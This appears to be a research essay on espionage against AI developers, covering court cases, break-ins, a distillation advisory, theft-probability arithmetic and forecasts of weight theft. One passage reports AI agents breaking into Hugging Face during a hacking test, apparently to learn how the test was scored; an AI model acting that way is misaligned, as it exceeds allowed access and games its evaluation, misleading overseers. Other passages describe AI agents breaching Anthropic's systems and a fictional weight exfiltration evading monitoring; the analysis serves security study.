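Protection against the most capable states remains an unsolved engineering problem. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it is running, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof device for storing and using weights ranked eighth. RAND had recommended work on both in 2024, so progress seems to have been slow. Some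 of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, and they acknowledge that the company could profit from several of their recommendations.

Anthropic's public promises are mostly about weights, although insights are easier to steal. This focus makes sense if the main worry is a criminal or a small state, which could run a stolen model but could do little with a training method. It makes less sense against a leading Chinese developer, which has the engineers to use the insights and could keep using them after a stolen model was out of date.

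## Known and alleged thefts from AI companies

In the best-proven theft from an AI developer, a Google engineer copied designs for the machines on which the company trains its models, and a jury convicted him. For other assets, such as models and training methods, the record as of December 2026 consists mostly of a failed lawsuit, a criminal charge awaiting trial, break-ins whose victims say they lost little, and an accusation for which the American government has published little evidence.

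| Asset | Incident | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre designs | Linwei Ding's copying of Google files | Seven convictions for trade secret theft |
| Algorithmic insights | Hacker in an OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Press report |
| Algorithmic insights | xAI's claim that OpenAI poached staff for their secrets | Two dismissals |
| Algorithmic insights, possibly | Recorder in an OpenAI conference room | Charge pending, not-guilty plea |
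| Internal business data | Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems | Agreed in outline by both companies |
| Use of a restricted model | Outsiders' access to Claude Mythos | Press reports, investigation by Anthropic |
| Outputs | Distillation by six Chinese companies | Accusation by American agencies, denied by China |
| Weights of small or older models | NovelAI, Meta and Mistral | Leaks that are well documented |
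| Weights of leading closed models | None known | No confirmed public case |

### Google's data-centre designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. The material covered Google's own AI chips, its networking cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

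He seems to have wanted the files for his own business. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs into a supercomputer for AI. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned. Prosecutors described his plans and sales pitches but did not describe a working copy of Google's system.

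In January 2026 the jury found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Prosecutors had pointed to his application for a government talent plan in Shanghai, in which he proposed to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. They also said he meant to benefit two organisations controlled by the Chinese government.

Judge Vince Chhabria didn't think this was enough, and in August he acquitted Ding on all the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports his view that prosecutors had shown no link between the Chinese government and the people Ding worked with in China. The timing also hurt the prosecution, because Ding applied for the talent plan in late 2023, months after he had uploaded the files. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions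 overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes that prosecutors proved the theft but not the state's involvement. Ding's had been the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, so there are currently none.

Each of the seven theft counts carried up to ten years, but in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500. A court in Taiwan had sentenced the main defendant in the TSMC case to ten years that April.

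### Departing staff and a hidden microphone

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get xAI's source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

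xAI tried again with more about one engineer, Li, whom it had sued separately. It argued that OpenAI had wanted to learn from him how xAI developed its Grok models. Lin dismissed this version in June and didn't allow a third. According to Konduparty (2026), she observed that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and found nothing to show that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets or knew that he had revealed any. OpenAI said that Li had never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets.

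A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit asks whether the alleged facts would amount to a wrong if they were true. Lin's rulings therefore didn't decide whether anyone took anything from xAI, but they show how hard it is to build a case against a new employer from a wave of departures.

The OpenAI bugging case looks more like traditional espionage. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device behind the television in a conference room used by executives. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, about six times that month near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. According to the FBI, it filmed him checking behind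 the television.

FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors say he had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for himself and his family for 12 October. They also say the Saudi government originally paid for his wife's and son's tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked them on another flight. The defence says the military member is related to Alfozan's wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* ("The OpenAI conference room bugging case", 2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

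Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a single charge of secretly recording conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial will start on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, though they say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that it was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). On 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond.

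If the FBI is right about the camera footage, there is strong evidence that Alfozan planted the device but little evidence of his motive. Executives discuss money, lawsuits and one another as well as technology, so the device may not have been meant to collect technical information. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data, but its protections for those files would not have stopped a microphone from recording conversations.

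### Break-ins

In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that in early 2023 a hacker had entered an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology but didn't reach the systems where it builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. This is probably the clearest known case of an outsider taking algorithmic insights from a leading developer, though nobody has said publicly how valuable they were. The public learned of the breach more than a year later, and only because people inside the company talked to a reporter.

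Cathedral, by contrast, sought publicity. Former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency founded the security company in 2026, and that October it said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than twelve hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents used flaws in an outside supplier's business software to reach meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

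Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic says the researchers saw some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, the code of its AI systems, or customers' conversations with its models. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) gives the fullest account.

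The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not fully following the programme's rules. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Cathedral sells security tools, so it benefits from alarming findings, and Anthropic has the opposite interest. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for *The Washington Post*. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

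Anthropic's reassurance is convincing about model weights but less so about insights, because some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models. A spy who reached Cathedral might have learned something useful without accessing a model.

In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. This was not typical industrial espionage, since the information had no commercial use to OpenAI.

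### Using a model without stealing it

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of an online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco. One of the members worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed where the model was located using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. The members had reportedly used Mythos continuously since its release, but not for cyberattacks.

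Anthropic said it was investigating. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company saw no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The group could apparently use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But the episode shows how information from one supplier's breach can help people exploit another supplier's access.

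### The distillation advisory

In a much larger alleged case, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say in an advisory of 8 September 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The agencies say the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness", but don't explain why they think so.

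Anthropic had given more precise figures that February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement. Scale alone can't show that, because ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. But a small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, when a developer is teaching a language model to reason or follow instructions. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples at one such stage for its R1 model. Millions of answers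 from a better model could therefore help a lot and still be a small part of a company's AI development.

The agencies support their accusation with lists of models and skills, but they do not show logs, account records or matching answers, and some of the details look wrong. They say DeepSeek drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed, and three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until August or September 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of R1 and V3 and gave the wrong end date. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and adapt.

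These mistakes don't make the main accusation false, and Anthropic's figures support it, although Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies may also have evidence they don't want to reveal. For example, they describe how the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers in case an American developer has tampered with them. That would be hard to learn from American customer records alone, so some of the information may have come from spying on the Chinese companies.

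China's foreign ministry attributed the country's AI to its own efforts, and its commerce ministry said American developers use distillation too. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it had collected contained some text written by OpenAI's models. That is plausible for R1, but it doesn't cover DeepSeek's later models or the other five companies.

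The agencies recommend that American developers share information about suspicious accounts and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers resembles Gus Weiss's 1982 proposal to feed the KGB flawed technology. It may work, but developers will also give bad answers to any paying customers they wrongly suspect.

### Is distillation theft?

American developers' terms of sale usually forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model. Anthropic also refuses to serve companies in China or under Chinese control. A company that uses false accounts and intermediaries to get round such a refusal knows that the seller would not agree to serve it. Having paid for the answers isn't much of a defence, because the seller agreed to sell them for other uses. Similarly, Boeing had invited the Soviet guest who picked up metal samples on his shoes, but not for that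 purpose.

The best counterargument is that breaking a contract isn't stealing. A customer who breaks the terms of use may owe damages or lose the account, but we don't normally call that theft. Under OpenAI's terms, customers own the answers they receive, as far as the law allows.

Training a model on the output of another company's model was also common long before the advisory. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. They published their method and the source of their data. The distillation by American developers that China's commerce ministry mentioned is partly different, because those developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, which nobody objects to.

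AI developers' complaints about distillation are also awkward because they trained their own models on vast numbers of books, articles and pictures, mostly without asking the people who made them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on the books was lawful but that keeping pirated copies was not. Developers reply that a distilled model competes directly with the original, whereas a model trained on novels doesn't replace the novels, though many writers and illustrators would say that AI competes directly with them.

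A developer's bad behavior doesn't give a rival permission to do the same, but it does weaken the claim that learning from someone's published work is itself theft. The judge's distinction in the authors' case is useful here too, because it depended on how Anthropic got the books, not on what its model learned from them. By that reasoning, a customer who signs up openly and then breaks the terms has a contract dispute with the developer, while a company that uses thousands of false accounts to extract reasoning the developer deliberately hides comes much closer to industrial espionage. The agencies' accusations include both kinds of conduct. For instance, they complain that MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code to write software, which is what other customers use it for.

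### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

The *International AI Safety Report* says there were no known, publicly confirmed cases of weight theft as of December 2025. This is true of the leading developers' closed models, but weights have leaked from other companies. In October 2022 someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sold AI-generated images, and its image model soon appeared on file-sharing networks. In late February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

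People who had been trusted with the Llama and Mistral files, or who got them from someone who had been, released them publicly, so espionage by a competitor doesn't explain these leaks. The Llama case also shows that an owner may have little time to react, because the files were soon on so many computers that Meta could not get them back.

By early December 2026, no developer, court or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had seen no sign of such a theft in the year's most serious incidents. As the victims of those incidents, however, they may not want to admit a theft or may not know of one.

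### China's own secrets

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so foreign spies have less reason to steal those. But the developers also have unreleased models, and they don't publish everything they know about training. Given what the NSA did to Huawei, it is very likely interested in DeepSeek.

Nobody has publicly proved a foreign theft from a Chinese AI developer, but China has complained about thefts from other technology organisations. In December 2024 its national cyber emergency centre said attackers it suspected of working for American intelligence had stolen trade secrets from an institute that designs advanced materials and from a large energy and digital technology company. Like the American advisory, the announcement gave the public little way to check it.

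The Chinese government has nevertheless acted as though its AI researchers were a target. In February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials feared that the Americans might detain an executive to use in negotiations, or that travellers might reveal confidential information, a concern similar to the one that once led Britain to try to keep its artisans at home. The following month *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports.

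On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

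Export controls mostly restrain companies that are willing to ask permission, so they will do more to stop a Chinese developer from moving its technology abroad than to stop a spy. The draft also leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. An American company could therefore still distil a Chinese model, often without needing to hide its identity.

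## What the prevalence of espionage says about the chance of AI theft

People who agree that technology theft is common can still draw opposite conclusions about AI. In August 2025 the blogger SE Gyges published a long criticism of *AI 2027*, a forecast in which China steals the weights of a leading American model. Gyges accepted that people will probably steal a language model if its owner's security is lax. But Gyges wrote that this is "true of any data that is worth money", and that other companies with important data don't usually talk about the risk so dramatically.

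Gyges also distrusted the forecast's emphasis on China. Gyges argued that the story of an arms race suits American AI companies that want government money and little regulation, and that repeating it helps start the race. One defender of the forecast replied that the predicted theft follows from the forecast's other assumptions. If AI agents speed up AI research, a Chinese developer will want the best ones, and an American rival is unlikely to share an unreleased model.

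Others read the same history as a warning. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites an FBI estimate that Chinese theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year, an accusation China rejects. It argues that the incentives to steal unreleased models are strong, so the next question is whether Chinese hackers have the means. The estimate gives this argument little support, because it is the top of a range that starts at $225 billion and also counts counterfeit goods and pirated software. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that AI developers would face "the full force of foreign espionage" once it became clear how much advanced AI mattered to military power.

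Despite the tone of their disagreement, Gyges and Aschenbrenner both expect a badly protected developer to lose its secrets. They differ mainly over how much would change after a theft.

Most major powers probably spy on foreign companies, so it would be unfair to treat China as uniquely guilty. That may be a reason for less indignation, but it doesn't make a theft any less likely. If anything, it adds suspects, since an American developer has to consider friendly governments as well as China, and a Chinese developer has to consider the NSA.

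### Which part of the chance history can tell us about

We can write the chance of a damaging theft as a product of three factors:

**P(damaging theft) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) × P(usable given success)**

The estimate has to be for a particular asset and period, such as the weights of a leading American model before 2030. "Usable" here means the thief can turn what it took into a real advantage.

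The prevalence of espionage is mainly evidence about the first factor. But most people who think about the subject already expect at least one state to try to steal AI, so more evidence of past spying can't raise their estimate by much. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Assumption | Attempt | Success | Usable | Damaging theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
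| Spying is even more common than we thought | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.5 | About 5% |
| Defences are much weaker than we thought | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% |

Raising the chance of an attempt from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the chance of theft by a tenth, while raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies it by five. Someone who wants a better estimate should therefore spend less time studying the history of spying and more time studying the developer's security.

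The first factor is less certain if we ask how hard the thief will try. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, argues that the most capable states can break into almost any target, but that doing so is expensive, so they have to choose their targets. They may spend millions of dollars finding an unknown software flaw, then lose it after one use if the victim notices and the software's maker fixes it. Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, thinks it realistic to expect these states to give the top AI companies high priority. That is plausible, but the general history of espionage shows only that states will try, and an ordinary attempt is much easier to stop than a top-priority one.

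### How likely is an attempt to succeed?

Recent evidence about the second factor is worrying. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale for protecting weights, which isn't enough to stop state hackers reliably (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This fits Dean's April 2025 forecast that the leading American company would be at about level 3 by the end of 2026.

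Outsiders have also gained partial access to an AI company's systems. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing in September 2026. Private code isn't the same as model weights, but it is likely to contain algorithmic insights.

A security level isn't enough to determine the probability of a theft, though. By Dean's definition, a developer is at level 4 for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating a standard state operation that tries to steal them in under two months. A developer below that level faces more than a 5 percent chance of losing them to such an operation, but the true figure could be 6 percent or 90 percent. The reviews therefore rule out little beyond a chance of 5 percent or less.

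The defences will probably improve, but perhaps not quickly. Participants at a November 2024 workshop on AI security in Berkeley, the source of several of Dean's estimates, considered whether the American government could bring a whole leading AI project to level 5 within six months if it made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion. Only 6 of 27 thought it could, and 15 disagreed.

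### What the thief can do with it

The third factor depends heavily on who the thief is. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the hardware to match OpenAI's prices. He allows for an exception if the public can't otherwise use the stolen model.

However, a thief may want something other than customers. A question on the forecasting site Manifold describes Russia as unable to make its own advanced chips and therefore badly placed to train leading models. It suggests that Russia could steal a model and use its few chips to run as many copies as possible. Weights would then be worth more to Russia than to a country that could train a good model itself, but Russia would still get less work out of them than a country with more chips.

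The history of espionage is mixed on how well thieves can use what they steal. The Soviet Union made good use of atomic secrets but much poorer use of IBM's computers. Neither case closely matches model weights, which work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable machines. The thief's supply of chips is probably the best basis for estimating how well it could use stolen weights.

### More than one thief

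The formula above assumes that only one state attempts the theft. If espionage is common, several states may try, and the prevalence of espionage then has a larger effect on the chance of theft.

Suppose five states each have a 10 percent chance of stealing a model. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41 percent. This is roughly four times the chance of theft with only one such state, even though no individual state is more capable.

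This is probably too high, for two reasons. First, the attempts aren't independent, because all five states face the same defences. If the developer has left a serious hole in its security, several may find it, and if it hasn't, all may fail. In the extreme case where they all succeed or all fail, the chance of a theft is 10 percent. Second, few states are as capable as the best. If one has a 10 percent chance and the other four have 2 percent each, the combined chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.98^4), or about 17 percent.

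The same arithmetic applies to one state that keeps trying. If each operation has a 5 percent chance of success, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one of 14 independent operations will succeed. A leading state could easily run that many. But if all 14 fail against the same defences, the chance of success was probably lower than 5 percent, and it will probably stay lower unless the state changes its methods or the developer's systems change. AI developers change their systems constantly, which fixes some weaknesses and creates others.

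The combined figure of 41 percent is the chance that at least one of the five states steals a model, so the chance that China does is lower. The state that succeeds may be able to do little with the weights, or may sell them to someone who can do more.

### The chance of at least one spy

A similar calculation shows why insiders are so hard to exclude. Let r be the chance that any one person with access is a spy, and n the number of people with access. Each person has a chance of 1 − r of being innocent, so the chance that everyone is innocent is (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one spy is therefore:

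**1 − (1 − r)^n**

| People with access | Spy rate of 0.1% | Spy rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% |

The 63 percent appears twice because 1,000 people at 0.1 percent and 200 people at 0.5 percent both give an average of one spy, which leaves a 37 percent chance of none. Cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 200 therefore helps as much as making each person five times less likely to be a spy. This reduction helps a great deal if the rate is 0.1 percent, but at 0.5 percent the remaining 200 people are still more likely than not to include a spy.

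Both rates come from the Manhattan Project, but the lower one is based on a wider group of people. Dean uses 0.5 percent, which he describes as roughly the rate of spies among the project's 1,000 most important employees. Los Alamos, for example, had four known Soviet spies among several thousand workers, or about 0.1 percent. The whole project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of them in construction and in the factories, and had ten or so known spies, which is less than 0.01 percent. At 0.01 percent, a group of 1,000 would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing a spy.

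The higher rate seems to fit AI researchers better, because intelligence services target people who know something useful and don't need spies among the builders. All these rates count only identified spies, so the true rates could be higher.

On the other hand, the Manhattan Project was unusual. The Soviet Union was a wartime ally, and many scientists sympathised with communism. The project was also in a hurry and could not be selective about whom it hired. AI researchers may have different reasons to pass on secrets, including money, loyalty to another country, threats to relatives abroad, or a belief that AI should be open to everyone. Nobody knows whether these motives will produce more spies than communism did.

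In January 2025 Dean asked ten participants in another security session about a hypothetical American government project with 200 top AI researchers. They gave a 51 percent chance that it would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had selected the researchers to avoid this, and about a 32 percent chance for a similar Chinese project. The American figure implies a rate of about 0.36 percent per researcher, which is between the two rates in the table. Because only ten people answered, this estimate is little more than an informed guess.

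Dean's own, more pessimistic forecast is that by December 2026, 20 of the 2,000 employees with access to important research at the leading American company will be compromised, a rate of 1 percent. The public record doesn't confirm anything like that rate, but undetected spies wouldn't appear in it.

A company can also have a spy without losing a model. A spy can memorize insights and pass them on but can't memorize a model's weights, so the calculation is much stronger evidence about the theft of insights than about the theft of weights.

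### Which past cases are comparable?

Estimating the chance of AI theft from history depends on choosing the right past cases. Forecasters call such a group of cases a reference class. AI theft fits into several reference classes, and the rate of theft differs greatly between them.

One reference class is technologies that a capable rival badly wanted, such as porcelain, the power loom and the atomic bomb. The famous cases in this class overstate how often theft succeeds. The rival got something in nearly all of them, which makes theft look almost certain, but they are famous partly because someone stole the secret. Histories of espionage seldom cover a factory that kept a process to itself until it was obsolete.

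The Soviet shopping lists are better evidence because they include the requests that collectors failed to meet. Each year the collectors met about a third of their requests, at least in part. If an unmet request had the same chance every year, about 70 percent would be met within three years, since 1 − (2/3)^3 is 0.70. This is close to the two-thirds to three-quarters that Gus Weiss reported. But most of the documents they acquired were unclassified, and few resembled a company's most closely guarded file. A similar effort would therefore probably have less than a one-in-three chance per year of stealing a leading model's weights, unless the developer's security is poor.

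A third possible class is computer files that a rich, capable organisation wanted to protect. Ladish cites the American F-35 fighter, whose designs he says China obtained through less secure contractors. China has denied stealing them. Ladish also describes Lapsus$, a group of young hackers who took source code and employees' passwords from the chip designer Nvidia in 2022. They got in by tricking people rather than with advanced hacking tools, and a state could surely do at least as well. But they took what they could reach, which may not have been what Nvidia guarded most closely.

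Gyges's comparison is with "any data that is worth money", a very broad class, and depends largely on the condition that security is lax. A well-run bank and a careless start-up both hold such data, but we wouldn't expect them to be equally likely to be robbed, or the same thief to spend as much on robbing each.

Model weights don't fit neatly into any of these classes. A model has to be on many connected servers to earn money, whereas an atomic bomb design could be kept in a safe. However, model weights are much too large to carry away in a notebook. Insights are much more like the secrets of the past. The historical record therefore gives good reason to expect that important insights will leak, but weaker reason to expect that a particular model's weights will.

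Even if some theft is nearly certain, a specific theft may be unlikely. *AI 2027* has China steal a particular model in February 2027. Gyges complained that the forecast as a whole needs many events to happen in the right way and at the right time. Some other readers thought it had too little theft and asked why China would steal only one model. The team replied that the American company would respond to the first theft by closing many of its fast internet connections, and that China, by then only a few months behind, would gain less from a second. They admitted that the choice was a toss-up. A forecast told as a single story has to choose one sequence of events, and history can make theft in general plausible without supporting that sequence.

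### What the lack of a confirmed weight theft shows

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is some evidence that such thefts are rare, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often a theft would become public.

If four developers have each kept a leading model closed for four years, that gives 16 developer-years. If each developer had a 20 percent chance per year of a theft that became public, the chance of seeing none would be 0.8^16, or about 3 percent. We can therefore be fairly confident that public thefts are less common than that. But if the 20 percent chance covers all thefts and only one in ten becomes public, the yearly chance of a public theft is 2 percent and the chance of seeing none is 72 percent. The absence of public thefts is then almost no evidence that the yearly chance of theft is below 20 percent.

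Ladish thinks that most attacks by states go undetected, because most of the targets listed in leaked NSA records never appear in public disclosures. That isn't quite proof, since the agency may have failed against some of them, and some victims may have detected an attack and kept quiet. Dean's ten participants were a little more optimistic. They gave a 47 percent chance that the American government would learn within a month if a state stole a leading model's weights in 2027, though the government wouldn't necessarily tell the public.

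There are some reasons to think that few thefts are missing from the record. One is that American agencies allege that six Chinese companies have used distillation. A company that already had a model's weights would have less need to distill the model, because it could generate as many answers as it liked on its own computers. The Chinese government might have stolen weights without giving them to companies, but it would then miss one of the main benefits of the theft.

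If a state has already stolen a leading model, the lack of visible consequences needs explaining. The thief may be using the model quietly, for instance to find flaws in software. Or the models of the past few years may not have been valuable enough for a theft to make much difference, in which case the third factor in the formula has so far been low. A secret theft would therefore be evidence that weights are easy to steal, but also that stealing those models did limited damage.

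The lack of confirmed thefts may be a poor guide to the next few years. Until recently, a rival could often get a similar model by other means within a few months, so a top-priority operation to steal one was hard to justify. If models become much better at AI research and developers keep the best ones to themselves, states will have more reason to mount such an operation.

### What forecasters expect

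The most widely quoted forecast comes from the Berkeley workshop in November 2024. Of the 27 participants who replied, 21 agreed that "a state actor will most likely steal frontier AI model weights" from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed.

The 78 percent figure is the share of participants who thought the theft was more likely than not, rather than an estimate of its probability. Someone who thought the chance was 55 percent could agree, and so could someone who thought it was 99 percent. People who attend a workshop on AI security are also more likely than most to consider it a serious problem, but they know more about it than most, and only two participants disagreed.

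Other forecasts are available from Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, and from Manifold, where they bet play money.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, November 2024 | A state steals a leading model's weights from an American company before 2030 | 27 participants | 21 agreed this was most likely |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | The weights of any system from a leading developer are stolen or leaked before 2030 | 6 forecasters | 65% |
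| Manifold, May 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta discloses a cyberattack and believes it lost a private model's weights, before 2027 | 36 traders | 41% |
| Manifold, on Russia | Authoritative sources publicly attribute a successful weight theft to a Russian actor before 2030 | 3 traders | 50% |

These questions cover different events. The Metaculus question includes leaks and covers any system from a leading developer, so a case like the posting of Meta's first Llama model online would probably count. The Manifold question about the four companies excludes thefts that the victim doesn't notice or doesn't announce. It also requires a cyberattack, so it might not cover an employee taking the files.

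The numbers don't fit together well either. A theft that becomes public and that investigators attribute to Russia is only one of many ways for weights to get out, so its probability should be far below the probability of a theft or leak of any kind. But three traders put it at 50 percent, not much less than the 65 percent on Metaculus. The May 2026 price of 41 percent is also very high for a period of under eight months. If the danger stayed constant, that price would imply a chance of well over 90 percent by 2030, for an event with much stricter conditions than the one on Metaculus.

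These sites add little to the workshop poll because they have so few forecasters and no real money at stake. Together, the poll and the sites show that people who follow the subject think a weight theft before 2030 is quite likely, which is reasonable given that two leading developers apparently can't yet keep out state hackers. The one forecast that is nearly due looks too high, since none of the four companies had disclosed such a theft by 5 December 2026 and only 26 days remained.

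## What a theft would change in AI risk

Most people who worry about a theft of model weights worry about its consequences. The leading developer might lose time it could have spent making AI safe. Someone might run a dangerous model without its safeguards. The two countries might also become more hostile and take more risks to beat each other.

### The two best-known scenarios

In his 2024 essay on locking down the labs, Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China. He feared that China would steal a later model that could do AI research by itself, just before an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves AI. China could then start its own explosion even if it had been far behind. In his view, the United States would have a reasonable margin to get safety right if it led by a year or two, but none if it led by only a month or two.

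He also predicted that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and it is hard to say whether he was right. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a leak, but a breakthrough passed on in conversation would leave little trace.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues (2025) tell a more detailed story in *AI 2027*. Chinese intelligence thinks it may have only one chance to steal model weights from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, because OpenBrain would tighten its security after a theft. It therefore waits for Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. In February 2027, attackers use an insider's credentials to take over about 25 servers, and each server sends out about 4 percent of the model. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours. A monitoring system detects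 the transfer too late to stop it.

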